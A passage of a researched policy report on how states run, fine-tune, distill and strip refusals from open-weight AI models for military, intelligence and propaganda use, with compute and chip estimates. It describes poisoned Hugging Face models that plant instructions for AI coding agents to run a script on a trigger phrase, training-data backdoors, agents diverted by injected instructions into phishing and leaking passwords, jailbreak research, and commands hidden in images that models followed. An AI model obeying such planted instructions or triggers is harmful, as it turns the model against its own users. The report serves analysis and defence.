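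These scans provide very little evidence about states. A model on a ministry's closed network would not appear in them, and the researchers often couldn't identify who owned the computers they did find. Most of the models were also fairly small. The study is more useful for showing that a hacker could use a model running on a stranger's computer. SentinelLABS points out that an attacker could send work to an exposed computer while its owner paid for the electricity. Nearly half of the computers also ran models that could use outside tools, so an intruder might be able to make them run code as well as write text. The attacker would not need an account with a developer or a machine of their own to run the model. SentinelLABS presents this as a risk and does not document a state doing it.

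### Risks to whoever downloads one

An unofficial copy of a model can also infect the computer of anyone who runs it. In November 2026 malspark found five "uncensored" models on Hugging Face that someone had rigged to do this. People had downloaded them 2,428 times by 27 November, though ThreatRoundup does not report how many computers were infected.

Two of the five had a malicious Windows program hidden in the same file as the weights. After an update on 26 November, the model began every answer with a command that would start the program if the user copied and ran it. The program could steal passwords, record keystrokes and take pictures through the webcam. The other three contained hidden instructions for AI coding agents to download and run a script whenever the user's message included a certain common phrase. Loading the files did nothing by itself, and antivirus scanners did not flag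 them.

ThreatRoundup says that neither of the accounts behind the models has a known link to a tracked hacking group, and the aims seem to have been theft and cryptocurrency mining. But an intelligence service could use the same trick to spy on another country's hackers. Three of the models had "cyber" in their names, which would have attracted people looking for help with hacking. A careful agency would inspect the files and run them on an isolated machine, but a contractor in a hurry might skip those precautions.

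An agency can reduce this risk by downloading the developer's original release and removing the refusals itself. It would then have to trust only the original developer, but it could not reliably detect hidden behavior by inspecting the model's billions of weights. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which as few as 250 malicious documents in the training data made a model misbehave when it received a particular prompt. There is no public evidence that a developer has planted such a trigger to target a foreign government. Still, an Iranian or Russian agency using a Chinese model would have to consider the possibility, as would a Chinese agency using an American one.

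Weak safeguards can also make an operator vulnerable to its own targets. In CAISI's 2025 tests, agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than those running on leading American models to obey malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task. In the simulations, the diverted agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away their users' passwords. If hackers use such an agent to read files on a victim's network, the victim could in principle plant instructions in those files. GLM-5.2 did much better. None of the publicly available attacks that CAISI tried succeeded against it, but when CAISI developed new attacks for each model, they succeeded sooner against GLM-5.2 than against the American closed models.

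## How much computing power does it take to run, adapt or train such a model?

A state can run one of the largest open-weight models on two servers, and can fine-tune a small model in less than a day on one chip. Training a model to match the best closed ones probably takes about a hundred thousand chips for several months, and very few organisations have that many chips.

Engineers measure the computation used in training in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. The estimates below use chips from Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market. Its A100, from 2020, can do about 3.1 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, and its H100, from 2022, about 10¹⁵ (a 1 followed by 15 zeros). Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so the training estimates assume they reach 40% of those speeds.

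### Running a model

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights. According to *Kimi K3*, the company's description of the model for developers, the weights are in a 4-bit format. Each weight therefore takes half a byte, and together they need about 1.4 TB of memory. Nvidia's H200 chip, a version of the H100 with more memory, holds 141 GB, so the weights alone require ten chips. These chips usually come eight to a server, so holding the weights takes two servers.

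In practice the model needs more memory than that. The downloadable files come to 1.56 TB, probably because some parts keep more than four bits, and the chips also need memory for the text they are working on. Two servers still have enough memory. On Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page, a user describes running K3 on sixteen H200s, apparently within days of its release. The weights took up 103 GB on each chip, and the system started in 13 minutes. It wrote 16.8 tokens a second with one request and about 147 a second in total with 54 at once, or nearly 13 million a day. This is one person's account, but it gives the settings in enough detail for others to check. The user also says K3 should run much faster on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, eight of which can hold it.

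Memory is the main obstacle to running K3. The model has 896 sub-networks, called "experts", and uses only 16 of them for any one token, so about 104 billion of its parameters are active at a time. Writing a token takes roughly two operations per active parameter, or 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP, and one H100 could in theory do that thousands of times a second. But the next token may need different experts, so all 2.8 trillion parameters have to stay in memory. A state with slower chips could therefore still run K3 if it had enough of them. A 13-billion-parameter model is far easier to run, since at 4 bits per parameter it takes up 6.5 GB and fits on a good laptop.

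Two servers would be enough for a small team of analysts or hackers. An intelligence service that wanted to process all its intercepted messages with K3 would need many more, and running a model at that scale can become a serious expense.

### Adapting a model

Training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token. Two of these, a multiplication and an addition, are used to make a prediction. The other four or so are used to work out how to change the parameter to improve that prediction. For a model like K3, only the active parameters count.

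Suppose engineers fine-tune a 13-billion-parameter model on 100,000 dialogues, roughly the scale at which Chinese military researchers adapted Meta's Llama to make a tool called ChatBIT. If each dialogue has 1,000 tokens and the model processes each one once, the training takes about 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP (6 × 13 billion parameters × 100 million tokens). One A100 GPU running at 40% of its top speed would need about 17 hours, or a little over two days for three passes through the data.

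This again leaves out memory. Standard training methods need about 16 bytes per parameter, because the computer stores the planned changes as well as the weights. A 13-billion-parameter model would need 208 GB, while the largest A100 has 80 GB. The engineers could spread the work over several chips, or they could fit it on a single chip by freezing the original weights and training a small set of additional ones. Retraining all of K3's weights in the standard way would take about 45 TB, or forty servers of eight H200s, although training only additional weights would need far fewer.

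Renting the chips for a job like this is cheap, and probably costs less than obtaining 100,000 good dialogues. Teaching a model a difficult skill through practice takes more computing than this example suggests, because the model must attempt each task many times, and most attempts may fail.

### Training a model from scratch

Developers of closed models rarely publish how much computing they use, but 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is a reasonable assumption for training a leading model, in line with outside estimates for the largest training runs of 2025. A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed would perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and finish the training in about 145 days. If each chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts, the site would need 140 megawatts of power.

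Developing a model takes more computing power than the final training run alone. In *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, testimony to Congress from the America First Policy Institute, Mahmood (2026) points out that experiments consume most of the computing power at many leading developers. A state that copied a published training method could skip some of these experiments, but it would still use computing power on its own mistakes.

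DeepSeek-V3 was trained on a smaller budget. In its December 2024 technical report, DeepSeek said it trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, with 37 billion parameters active for each token. The rule gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The company used 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, for 2.8 million chip-hours. It priced these at $2 each to get its widely quoted figure of $5.6 million, which excludes earlier experiments and is not the purchase price of the chips.

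| Job | Main assumption | FLOP | Chips and time | Rental at $2 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running Kimi K3 | 4 bits per parameter | 2 × 10¹¹ per token | 16 H200s for as long as it runs | About $770 a day |
| Fine-tuning a 13-billion-parameter model | 100 million tokens, seen once | 8 × 10¹⁸ | One A100 for 17 hours | About $35 |
| Training DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion active parameters, 14.8 trillion tokens | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 2,048 H800s for 57 days | $5.6 million |
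| Training a leading closed model | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the final run | 5 × 10²⁶ | 100,000 H100s for 145 days | About $700 million |

DeepSeek-V3 took about 400,000 times as much computing as the fine-tuning job, and the leading model would take about 150 times as much as DeepSeek-V3. Training K3 probably took an amount between those two. If Moonshot trained it on 30 trillion tokens, which is a guess, the initial training took about 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and 10,000 H100s could have done it in less than two months. Later training would add to this, perhaps a lot. But in Moonshot's own tests K3 comes close to leading American models on many tasks, so a state may be able to build a model nearly as capable as the leading ones with much less than 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

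### What distillation saves

Distillation can replace some of this computing. Developers use a lot of computing power to have models attempt hard problems repeatedly and to reinforce the attempts that succeed. A second model can learn from the finished solutions without repeating the trial and error.

DeepSeek compared the two methods in its 2025 paper on R1, its reasoning model. Its researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by trial and error, and it solved 47% of the problems from an American mathematics competition. They fine-tuned another copy on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1, a method called distillation, and that copy solved 73%. DeepSeek concluded that distillation worked better for the smaller model and needed less computing power, though this doesn't count the computing power used to build R1.

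The student still needs the broad knowledge that comes from initial training. The largest campaign that Anthropic has alleged involved 28.8 million exchanges with Claude. If they averaged 2,000 tokens each, they would contain about 58 billion tokens, or 0.4% of what DeepSeek used to train V3. Even if the exchanges were ten times longer, they could not replace the initial training. They are valuable because they are much better examples than most text on the internet, especially of skills such as coding and using tools.

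A student model also learns only from the teacher's answers and doesn't receive its weights, so it may do badly on tasks that the questions didn't cover. The White House acknowledged in an April 2026 memo that distilled copies lack the full capabilities of the American originals, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Distillation saves only part of the cost of training a model, whereas stealing its weights would save all of it.

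Nobody outside a laboratory can easily measure how large that part is. Just Security writes that the gain probably depends on the capability the laboratory wants, the design of its model and its skill. Mahmood also concedes that the effect on Chinese AI is hard to estimate, but he argues that distillation probably explains why Chinese models stay a steady few months behind American ones. That is possible, but companies that read the same research and get new chips later than their rivals might lag by a similar amount without distillation.

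For a state with few chips, the most useful teacher model might be an open-weight one, because no American company could cut off access by banning an account. The state could run K3 on two servers, generate 100 million tokens of examples in about eight days at the speed the Hugging Face user measured, and then fine-tune a small model on them in less than a day.

### The allegations of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax and more than 3.4 million to Moonshot. OpenAI made similar accusations against DeepSeek that month and said most of the hostile distillation it saw came from China, and some from Russia.

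On 10 June Anthropic wrote to two senators about Alibaba. Kundu, in *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities*, reports that Anthropic blamed operators linked to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory for the 28.8 million exchanges, made through about 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Each account averaged about 26 exchanges a day, no more than a busy programmer might have, so a single account would look ordinary. This may be why such campaigns can last for weeks.

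Anthropic has the logs, so it is in a good position to count the exchanges. But it has not published enough for outsiders to check who was behind them or how the answers were used. Anthropic also had a policy goal. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba Of Large-Scale AI Theft* notes that the letter urged Congress to restrict chip exports further and punish distillation.

Alibaba seems to have said little. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that the company had not answered a request for comment. The article quotes Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who disputed Anthropic's motives more than its facts. He called distillation a common industry technique and saw the accusation as an attempt to hold China back.

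On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the US government had information that Moonshot had used Anthropic's Fable model to help develop K3, through an internal platform that kept switching between ways of reaching the model. He also accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with Nvidia's restricted GB300 processors and using similar ones in Thailand (Hamit, 2026, *White House accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing US technology*). Moonshot had not responded publicly at the time. The Chinese foreign ministry did not address the details, and its spokesperson attributed China's AI progress to "self-reliance" (Gokce, 2026, *China says AI progress driven by ‘self-reliance’*).

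*AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers objected to the lack of evidence for the claims, and that some pointed to K3's technical innovations. Hamit reports that some industry experts also questioned whether Fable could have been the main source of K3's abilities, given how little time passed between the two launches. That is a fair doubt, but it doesn't rule out Moonshot using Fable's answers late in training, when distillation would help most.

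None of these accusations shows a state using a distilled model. The Pentagon added Alibaba to its list of Chinese military companies on 8 June, and Alibaba is challenging the listing in court. If the accusations are true, Chinese companies can get large amounts of data from closed models despite bans, and a state laboratory could presumably use the same methods.

Those methods are for sale. *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must*, an April 2026 report by the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, describes a market of relay services that pass requests on to American models and hide where the requests came from. One service, CloseAI, advertises distillation as a use for its product and lists Alibaba, Tencent and Tsinghua University among its customers. Another, Chatfire, handles over $1 million of usage a day and supplies more than 70 smaller sellers.

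The committee also claims that entities answerable to the Chinese state can access every prompt sent through these services, because the traffic crosses networks run by state telecoms companies. This is probably overstated, because such traffic is normally encrypted. A telecoms company would see that a customer was using the service but could not read the prompts. The relay operator could read them, and Chinese authorities could demand that it hand them over.

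### China's chips

Of the four states, only China has trained models close to the best American ones. Its companies get their chips in four ways, and the House Select Committee on the CCP gives estimates for each. The committee wants tighter export controls, and nearly all its findings lead to a bill or penalty it supports, but much of its evidence comes from court cases and press reports that others can check.

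China's production of AI chips is limited. US officials estimated that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025. Its best chip, the Ascend 910C, is roughly comparable to Nvidia's H100. According to research the committee cites, only 5 to 20% of the Ascend chips it makes work, compared with 60 to 80% of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Memory is an even tighter limit. The high-bandwidth memory China was expected to make in 2026 would be enough for about 275,000 910Cs.

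Huawei also has parts made abroad. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made nearly three million of the main computing components for Huawei's chips after another Chinese company, Sophgo, ordered them as its own. Each 910C chip uses two, so Huawei could assemble well over a million chips from them if it could get enough memory. Production figures for China alone may therefore underestimate how many chips Huawei can assemble.

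Chinese companies can also buy some American chips legally. Since January 2026 the US government has considered licences for the H200 case by case, and Beijing has approved purchases by Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance that could total more than 400,000 chips. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100. If the three companies split 400,000 chips evenly, each would have about 133,000, enough for a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in under four months. But approval does not guarantee delivery, and the companies also need chips to serve their customers.

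The third way is to rent chips abroad. American export controls restrict where chips can be sent, but in April 2026 they did not prevent Chinese companies from remotely using chips in other countries. ByteDance was reportedly deploying about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200s in Malaysia through a company called Aolani Cloud. A B200 is more than twice as fast as an H100, so the site could complete the same training run in about six months. Alibaba also reportedly trained recent Qwen models in Southeast Asia. A military laboratory might not want to send classified data to Malaysia, but it could wait for a company to train a model there and then copy the weights, which fit on a few disks.

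The last way is smuggling, which is the hardest to measure because most public cases are failed attempts. In the largest, US prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two associates in March 2026 for allegedly diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. In another case that month, the defendants had allegedly tried to buy 750 servers for $170 million, or about $227,000 each. At that price, $2.5 billion would buy about 11,000 servers, or about 88,000 chips if each server held eight. Newer servers cost more, so the actual number of chips may be much lower, but it is probably in the tens of thousands.

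Some smuggled chips may already be in use. A senior US official told Reuters in February 2026 that DeepSeek had Blackwell chips, which the US bars from export to China, probably at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. An earlier press report put the number at several thousand. Five thousand B200s could repeat the training of DeepSeek-V3 in about nine days, but would take more than three years to perform 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

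Running a cluster of this size also takes experience. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing files about the company's AI supercomputers while he worked for a Chinese start-up. Mahmood quotes a message in which Ding said they only had to "replicate and upgrade" Google's system of ten thousand chips.

The committee concludes that China could not have a competitive AI industry without Western supplies. This is plausible for chips, but the committee underestimated what Chinese companies would do with them. It described Moonshot as a maker of lightweight, efficient models, and three months later Moonshot released K3, one of the largest open-weight models.

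Most of these chips belong to companies, and nobody has published a reliable count of those in military hands. The report's clearest case of a military buyer is China's National University of Defense Technology, which bought chip-design software through front companies. The American seller, Cadence, agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million. China's government could probably take over a company's cluster in an emergency, or ask for the finished model. So China can train models near the frontier, but it is less clear whether its army could do so by itself.

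### Russia, Iran and North Korea

Russia has enough computing power to train a sizeable model, but probably not one near the frontier. Yandex, its largest internet company, said in 2021 that it had three clusters with about 3,800 A100s in total. Repeating DeepSeek-V3's training on those chips would take less than three months, but a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take over 30 years. More chips have arrived despite sanctions. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that an Indian drug company had shipped 1,111 advanced Dell servers to Russia within a few months. If each server held eight chips, the shipments would add nearly 9,000 chips, though it isn't clear who received them.

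Russian developers' releases fit this estimate. In November 2025 Sber, a state-controlled bank, published the weights of a GigaChat model that it says it trained from scratch. The model has 702 billion parameters, 36 billion of them active at a time, which makes it nearly the same size as DeepSeek-V3. A Russian agency that wants a more capable model would do better to adapt a Chinese one, and Russia has the hardware to do so.

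There is no reliable public count of Iran's AI chips, and sanctions prevent it from buying them openly. Iranian developers have published Persian-language models, including Dorna, a fine-tuned version of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which is good evidence that Iran can adapt small models. Running a model like K3 would take only two servers, and the Chinese cases involved hundreds or thousands, so a government could probably get two through a front company. There is no sign that Iran could assemble the thousands of chips it would need to train a large model of its own.

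North Korea's hardware is even harder to assess, but on the public evidence it may be able to run and fine-tune only small models at home. Money may not be the obstacle, since the FBI blamed North Korea for stealing about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025, twice the rental cost of the frontier run in the table. But no supplier could easily deliver 100,000 chips to North Korea unnoticed, and the country would struggle to power them. However, North Korean operatives already work abroad under false identities and could rent the few servers needed to run one of the largest open-weight models in another country, at some risk that the provider would notice them.

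## What have militaries and security services built or adapted so far?

China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), has the longest public record of adapting AI models for military work. Its researchers publish in academic journals, and its units post many of their purchasing requests online. Other militaries publish less, so this record does not prove that China has done more.

The evidence also varies in strength. A research paper shows that someone ran an experiment. A tender, a public request for bids on a contract, shows that a unit wanted something, though it may never have received it. A prototype is a working version its makers have demonstrated, and a fielded system is one that soldiers, analysts or police use in their jobs. Nearly all the public evidence on Chinese military language models consists of papers and tenders.

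Removing safety restrictions is an issue mainly for AI systems that take instructions in words, and many military systems are not language models. A drone that recognises tanks in video, for example, has no refusals to remove, because nobody trained it to answer requests.

### ChatBIT

The first well-documented case is ChatBIT, a chatbot for military questions that six Chinese researchers described in a June 2024 paper. They came from three institutions, two of which belong to the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's leading research body. Reuters reported on the paper that November. According to TRT World's account of the Reuters report, Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, called the paper the first substantial evidence that PLA experts were systematically trying to use open-weight models for military purposes.

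The researchers fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 on 100,000 military dialogues, a job that one rented chip could finish in a day or two. They wanted the model to gather and process intelligence and give commanders reliable information for operational decisions. They also planned to explore using it for strategic planning, training simulations and command decisions.

The researchers wrote that ChatBIT outperformed some other models that were roughly 90% as capable as GPT-4, but did not explain how they defined performance or say whether anyone had put the tool into service. Reuters could not confirm what it could do or how much computing power it used, and neither the researchers nor their institutions answered questions. The researchers say they built the model, but there is no public evidence that anyone uses it.

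Meta's terms prohibited military use and espionage, and the company called any PLA use of its models "unauthorised and contrary to our acceptable use policy". Meta had few ways to enforce those terms against people who already had the weights. It also argued that a single outdated American model was irrelevant when China was investing more than a trillion dollars to overtake the United States in AI. Within days, Meta announced that American defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama.

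Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, doubted that the researchers had achieved much. She called 100,000 dialogues "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens that developers use to train most models. But those trillions are for initial training, which Meta had already done, and the researchers were only fine-tuning the finished model. A hundred thousand examples can be enough to teach such a model the vocabulary and style of a particular job. Her point is stronger as a warning against expecting new abilities, since the dialogues could hardly have turned a fairly small model into a competent military planner.

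TRT World's account does not mention refusals. Meta published Llama 2 in a chat version with refusal training and a base version without it. If the researchers started from the base version, they had no refusals to remove, whereas fine-tuning the chat version may itself have weakened its refusals.

In another research paper from about the same time, two researchers at the Chinese state-owned aircraft maker AVIC described using Llama 2 to train strategies for jamming an enemy's electronics from the air. The task is so specialised that the model's general refusals were probably not much of an obstacle.

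### The DeepSeek tenders

DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, which gave the PLA a strong open-weight model from a Chinese company. Reuters saw a dozen tenders from PLA entities that year mentioning DeepSeek's models and one mentioning Alibaba's Qwen, according to the Taipei Times (2025). Some of the research came from a study by Cheung and Kai-shing Lau in the Jamestown Foundation's *China Brief* (2025). The full review covered hundreds of papers, patents and procurement documents, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek emerges as key AI partner in China’s military research*. But NDTV's *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms* notes that Reuters could not verify all the tenders Jamestown had seen, and that DeepSeek and the Chinese defence ministry did not respond to its questions.

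The review also covered the P60, a military vehicle that the state-owned arms maker Norinco unveiled in February 2025. Reuters described it as powered by DeepSeek and able to carry out combat-support operations autonomously at 50 kilometres an hour. Norinco unveiled it weeks after R1's release, which left little time to build a vehicle around that model. A large language model would also be poorly suited to steering and braking, which need instant reactions. DeepSeek may interpret orders or help plan the vehicle's tasks while other software drives, but Norinco did not answer Reuters' questions. On this evidence the P60 is a prototype, and there is no sign that refusals mattered to its design.

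Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-based system could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a task that would take human planners 48 hours. Besides speed, a commander would need to know how often the assessments were right.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has studied PLA tenders on a much larger scale. Its report *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) is based on thousands of requests published between January 2023 and December 2024. Nearly all of them came before DeepSeek was well known, so the study is better evidence of what the PLA wanted from AI in general than of which language models it chose.

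The same three researchers described a longer period of tenders in an essay for Foreign Affairs. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* summarises their findings. The tenders include requests for drone swarms, ship tracking, satellite warfare and deepfakes. Many set short deadlines, which suggests that the PLA is paying for many cheap experiments and expects some to fail. The researchers also say that Chinese officers and soldiers already use AI to simulate battlefields and model how an enemy would behave. That would count as a fielded system, but it is used for training and planning and may not involve a language model.

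The PLA lacks some of the data it would need for more ambitious systems, such as classified images of military equipment and recordings of signals from different radars. A unit can download an open-weight model that writes fluent Chinese and summarises reports, but it has to collect this data itself before the model can, for example, recognise an American radar.

### What the units asked for

*The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by two of the CSET researchers, McFaul and Bresnick, describes more recent tenders that name particular language models. One request, from August 2025, was for a DeepSeek-based system to translate documents, pick out key information, answer questions, analyse flight paths and compare images. Another unit wanted DeepSeek to help command a group of unmanned vehicles. Much of the first request is ordinary office work, and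 a commercial model would do most of it without refusing.

A March 2025 tender from Anhui Province is closer to the activities that safeguards are meant to prevent. A military unit wanted a cyber range, a simulated network where people practise attacking and defending computers. The system had to work with "DeepSeek and other large models" and include "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". A model that refused to help with intrusions would be of little use for this training. However, DeepSeek's models were already weak at refusing such requests, and might have complied if the prompt described an authorised exercise.

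Another request was for a DeepSeek model that would work with systems for propaganda and "psychological attack". A unit might run into refusals if it asked such a model for threats against named people. None of the requests that McFaul and Bresnick quote includes an instruction to remove refusals. The units may not have needed one, may have left the matter to the supplier, or may have put such details in unpublished documents.

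In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips to run "DeepSeek-70B" and Qwen-32B for research on how objects appear to radar and infrared sensors. The first is probably a 70-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning Llama, an American model, on answers from R1. Refusals would seldom matter in this kind of scientific modelling.

To McFaul and Bresnick's knowledge, China's commercial laboratories, not its government, develop its most capable models. The PLA seems mainly to be adapting these companies' models to its own work. McFaul and Bresnick acknowledge that their evidence cannot show how widely the PLA uses such systems. They also argue for tighter restrictions on chips, but a tender is better evidence that a unit wants American technology than that the technology made a difference to it.

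Patents and sales material need similar caution. Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes*, a June 2025 study of AI in PLA intelligence work, covers the adaptation of foreign and Chinese models and discusses a December 2024 patent application. Recorded Future did not check the technical claims, and warns that organisations making or selling such tools have an incentive to exaggerate what the tools can do.

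### Training on American models' answers

Chinese military researchers have also used American models that they cannot download. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents on distillation in July 2026. Cheung had analysed over 60 of the papers, and Reuters found about two dozen more military-linked cases.

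In one of the papers, researchers from PLA Unit 96941 in Beijing wanted a model to summarise software code. They considered outside models unsuitable for classified information, so they had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write summaries and used them to train a Chinese model that could run entirely inside military networks. AsiaOne reports that the researchers used GPT-3.5 to process sensitive military code, which would seem to conflict with their concern about outside models. Perhaps they sent OpenAI only code that they considered safe to share and kept the rest for their own model.

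They reported no significant difference between the two models' summaries in accuracy, completeness or concision. That is plausible because the task was so narrow and GPT-3.5 was already old when the paper appeared in 2025. Reuters describes Unit 96941 as an intelligence and cyberwarfare unit. Cheung (2026), in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, thinks it may belong to the Rocket Force, which controls China's land-based missiles, because that force's unit numbers begin with 96.

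The researchers built and tested a model, but the evidence that anyone uses it is no better than for ChatBIT. They said they built it for secrecy. GPT-3.5 readily summarises code, so they had little reason to worry about refusals, but they did have to get around OpenAI's restrictions on who may use its models and for what.

Other papers in the review use distillation to make a model small enough for military equipment. Researchers at the PLA's National University of Defence Technology shrank an image-processing model so that a drone could analyse live video and support targeting decisions even after losing contact with its operators. Researchers at the Academy of Military Science ran a compressed target-recognition model on tactical hardware in simulated operations with drones, ships and unmanned submarines. Both papers describe experiments, and neither system would have refusals to remove.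 Engineers also use distillation to compress their own models, so "more than 80" is not a reliable count of cases in which the PLA copied American language models.

### Research on defeating safeguards

A few of the papers deal directly with safeguards. In one, academics at the PLA's Army Engineering University reviewed methods for jailbreaking models whose weights the attacker does not have. They proposed distilling knowledge of these attacks into small, fast tools that could run continuously, and noted that such tools work well against commercial models with strong safety training. The PLA could use this research to get forbidden answers from a closed model, or to test how easily an enemy could attack its own models.

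Both purposes also seem plausible for work at Nanjing University of Science and Technology, which has close ties to the defence industry. Its researchers hid written commands in pictures of tanks and warships, and Cheung reports that GPT-4o and two versions of Claude followed them. An army that planned to use such a model to examine reconnaissance photographs would want to know whether an enemy could manipulate it by painting instructions on a tank.

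Cheung argues that some Chinese research aims to hide evidence of distillation. In one example that fits his argument well, researchers affiliated with the PLA's Cyberspace Force and its Information Engineering University studied how to remove watermarks, the hidden patterns that can reveal where a model came from, while keeping the abilities the model had learned. Another example, from the University of Science and Technology of China, fits less well. Judging by its title and Cheung's note, it describes a way to tamper secretly with a model that several parties train together, rather than a way to hide that a model was copied.

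He also points out that Chinese journals often take one or two years to publish, so papers from 2025 describe experiments on models from 2023 and 2024. He treats the papers as a minimum estimate of what the researchers can do now. This is reasonable when judging their technical skill, but a published experiment may not have led to anything further.

Cheung and Anthropic both warn that distilled models may lose the original model's safeguards. Most of the systems in these papers, however, do one narrow job, such as summarising code or finding ships, where it makes little difference whether a model can refuse requests. A hacking assistant distilled from Claude would be more worrying, but none of the papers Cheung describes shows the PLA building one.

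### The House report on Chinese models

In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the CCP published a joint report on Chinese open-weight models. They spent seven months on it, mostly studying why American companies use these models. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) names Airbnb, DoorDash and the coding company Anysphere as the committees' main examples.

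The military part of the report links DeepSeek and Qwen to PLA cyber training, which is consistent with the Anhui tender. It covers military visits to Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), and an annex discusses Zhipu's relationship with the Cyberspace Force, the PLA's cyber operations branch. The US Commerce Department had already placed Zhipu on its Entity List, which restricts what American firms may sell to listed companies.

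A visit is weaker evidence than a contract, because officers tour many technology companies and may buy nothing. But the Cyberspace Force has an obvious reason to be interested in Zhipu, whose GLM models are unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The force could download the models' weights like anyone else, so a closer relationship would be more useful if it provided early access to a new model, engineers to adapt it, or a version that Zhipu never released.

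The committees say that someone could strip the safeguards from Zhipu's newest model for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing, but this does not show that the PLA has done it. The committees also relied partly on classified briefings and attached a classified annex, so they may have evidence that outsiders can't check. Their report is partly an argument for the United States to build its own alternatives and penalize Chinese companies that copy American models.

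John Moolenaar, who chairs the Select Committee, had gone further in January 2026. *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military* (Nellis, 2026) reports that he wrote to the Commerce Secretary that Nvidia had given DeepSeek extensive technical help with models that China's military later used. In the public tenders, PLA units asked for DeepSeek's models. Some units quite likely got them, since anyone can download the models, but the tenders alone don't establish how the units used them.

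### Police and surveillance

Chinese security services have different needs, especially for sorting through what people write and do. TRT World mentions a June 2024 paper on using Llama for "intelligence policing", to process large amounts of data and help police make decisions. Researchers at North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Claude 3 Haiku to generate examples for training a model that sorts text. They proposed using the trained model for social media monitoring and content moderation.

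Engineers at China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned defence company, used distillation to fit security models onto the small processors inside street cameras. The models are meant to pick out individual faces in a crowd, even in poor light. Cheung notes that most of the public-security research he reviewed distils Chinese models, which means much of this work does not depend on American companies.

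OpenAI has described something closer to a working product than these research papers. In February 2025, it banned accounts whose users had asked ChatGPT to help debug a surveillance tool. The tool apparently collected social media posts about protests against the Chinese government in Western countries, and its users claimed to send their findings to Chinese embassies and intelligence agents. OpenAI thought the tool itself ran on a version of Llama. It found out about the developers because they had also used ChatGPT, but could not confirm how well the tool worked or whether any agency received the reports.

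Political censorship may be a bigger problem for this work than safety refusals. An analyst looking for posts about Tiananmen needs a model that will recognise and discuss the subject. A security service might therefore remove political restrictions from the models its analysts use but keep them in the models available to the people it watches. The published papers do not describe this, and a model that only sorts posts into categories may not need such changes.

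### Russia

Russia has national models, including GigaChat, from the state-controlled bank Sber, and a family of models from Yandex. President Putin complained in November 2023 that Western AI systems ignored or "cancelled" Russian culture, and he wanted Russian alternatives. He objected to the political and cultural content of the answers, not to refusals to help with weapons or hacking. GigaChat could be useful to the military, but its existence is not evidence of a military version.

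The Russian defence ministry announced a department for AI weapons in 2022, but the better evidence of military use comes from the battlefield. In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence service described the V2U, an attack drone that Russia was using against Ukraine. The service said the drone could search for and select targets by itself, using an Nvidia module on a Chinese-made computer board. The claim about how independently it chooses targets calls for some caution because it comes from Russia's enemy. The V2U uses image recognition and has no trained refusals.

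CopyCop is a Russian propaganda network that runs hundreds of fake news websites. Its best-known operator is John Mark Dougan, a former American police officer who lives in Moscow. In September 2025, analysts at Insikt Group reported that the network was writing its articles with uncensored versions of Meta's Llama 3 running on its own machines. They had earlier found it using OpenAI's models. They believed that the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, supported the operation.

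If this is right, a state-linked actor is running CopyCop on models without refusals. Running their own copies also meant that OpenAI could no longer monitor the operators, and it is hard to tell whether they cared more about avoiding monitoring or avoiding refusals. Refusals do not seem to have been much of an obstacle, since CopyCop had already produced plenty of propaganda with OpenAI's models.

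### Iran and North Korea

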